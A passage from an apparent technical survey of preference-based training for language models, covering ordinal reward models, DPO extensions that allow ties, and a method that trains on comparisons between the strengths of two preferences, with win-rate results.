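Grading answers individually has had little effect so far. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each rating on a bounded scale, so unanimous labels can't produce an infinite gap between two answers' scores. Adding labels of good, normal or bad, which can't distinguish two good answers, changed average benchmark scores by between −0.3 and +1.0 points, depending on the model's size and the benchmarks included.

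Judges can also declare ties, though many datasets forbid or discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds two older statistical models of ties to DPO. In one of them, judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α, so the better answer wins with probability σ(gap − α). With the paper's value of α = log 3, half of evenly matched pairs end in a tie. At a gap of 6, judges then fail to pick the better answer 0.74% of the time, compared with 0.25% when they can't declare a tie. Allowing ties roughly triples the information in each label, but that information still shrinks exponentially as the gap grows.

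In experiments on translation and summarization, adding close pairs to plain DPO's training data reduced quality. Both versions of DPO that allow ties could use the same pairs without this loss. The close pairs were selected using an automatic quality score or a DPO model, so the experiments didn't test ties declared by people.

### Comparing one preference with another

People may find it hard to put a number on a preference but easy to say which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu and colleagues train on these comparisons by using the model's fitted gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. They hold this margin fixed during each update because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

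If two preferences involve the same weak answer, asking which preference is stronger is the same as asking which of the two good answers is better. The method therefore adds most when the preferences concern different prompts, where comparing the answers directly would make no sense. For instance, a judge could say that the correct paracetamol dose beats a dangerous one by more than "Ramaphosa" beats "Zuma".

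The largest reported improvement comes from a test with 7,500 preferences from UltraFeedback and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Chittepu and colleagues paired the preferences at random and used UltraFeedback's AI-written scores to decide which preference in each pair was stronger. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO.

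| Training method | Training examples | Win rate over plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with margins from the scores | 7,500 | 60% |
| Comparisons of preferences | 7,500 | 57% |
| Comparisons of preferences | 15,000 | 71% |
| Comparisons of preferences | 30,000 | 77% |
| Comparisons of preferences | 60,000 | 77% |
| Comparisons of preferences | 120,000 | 72% |

The 17-point gain, from 60% to 77%, required at least four times as many training examples. With the same number of examples, comparing preferences did slightly worse, so extra training may explain part of the gain. Chittepu and colleagues checked this on the full dataset by giving the ordinary methods a second pass through the data. The best ordinary method then reached 59.5%, against 62.4% for comparing preferences. They did not run this check on the small dataset.

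A more realistic test used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the strength of preferences drawn from a set of 5,000. The resulting model beat plain DPO in 62.2% of comparisons, while the model with score margins beat it in 56.9%. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks answers correctly, all the methods scored about the same.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from information about strength. In one test, Chittepu and colleagues added errors to the labels, mostly where the two preferences were similar in strength. At the highest noise level, labels for preferences two points apart in strength were right only 53% of the time, yet the win rate rose from 56% to 59%. When they flipped labels at random regardless of difficulty, the win rate fell. Random pairing also makes the model learn from strong preferences more often, which may help by itself. None of these labels came from people,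 who would have to read two prompts and four answers to provide each one.
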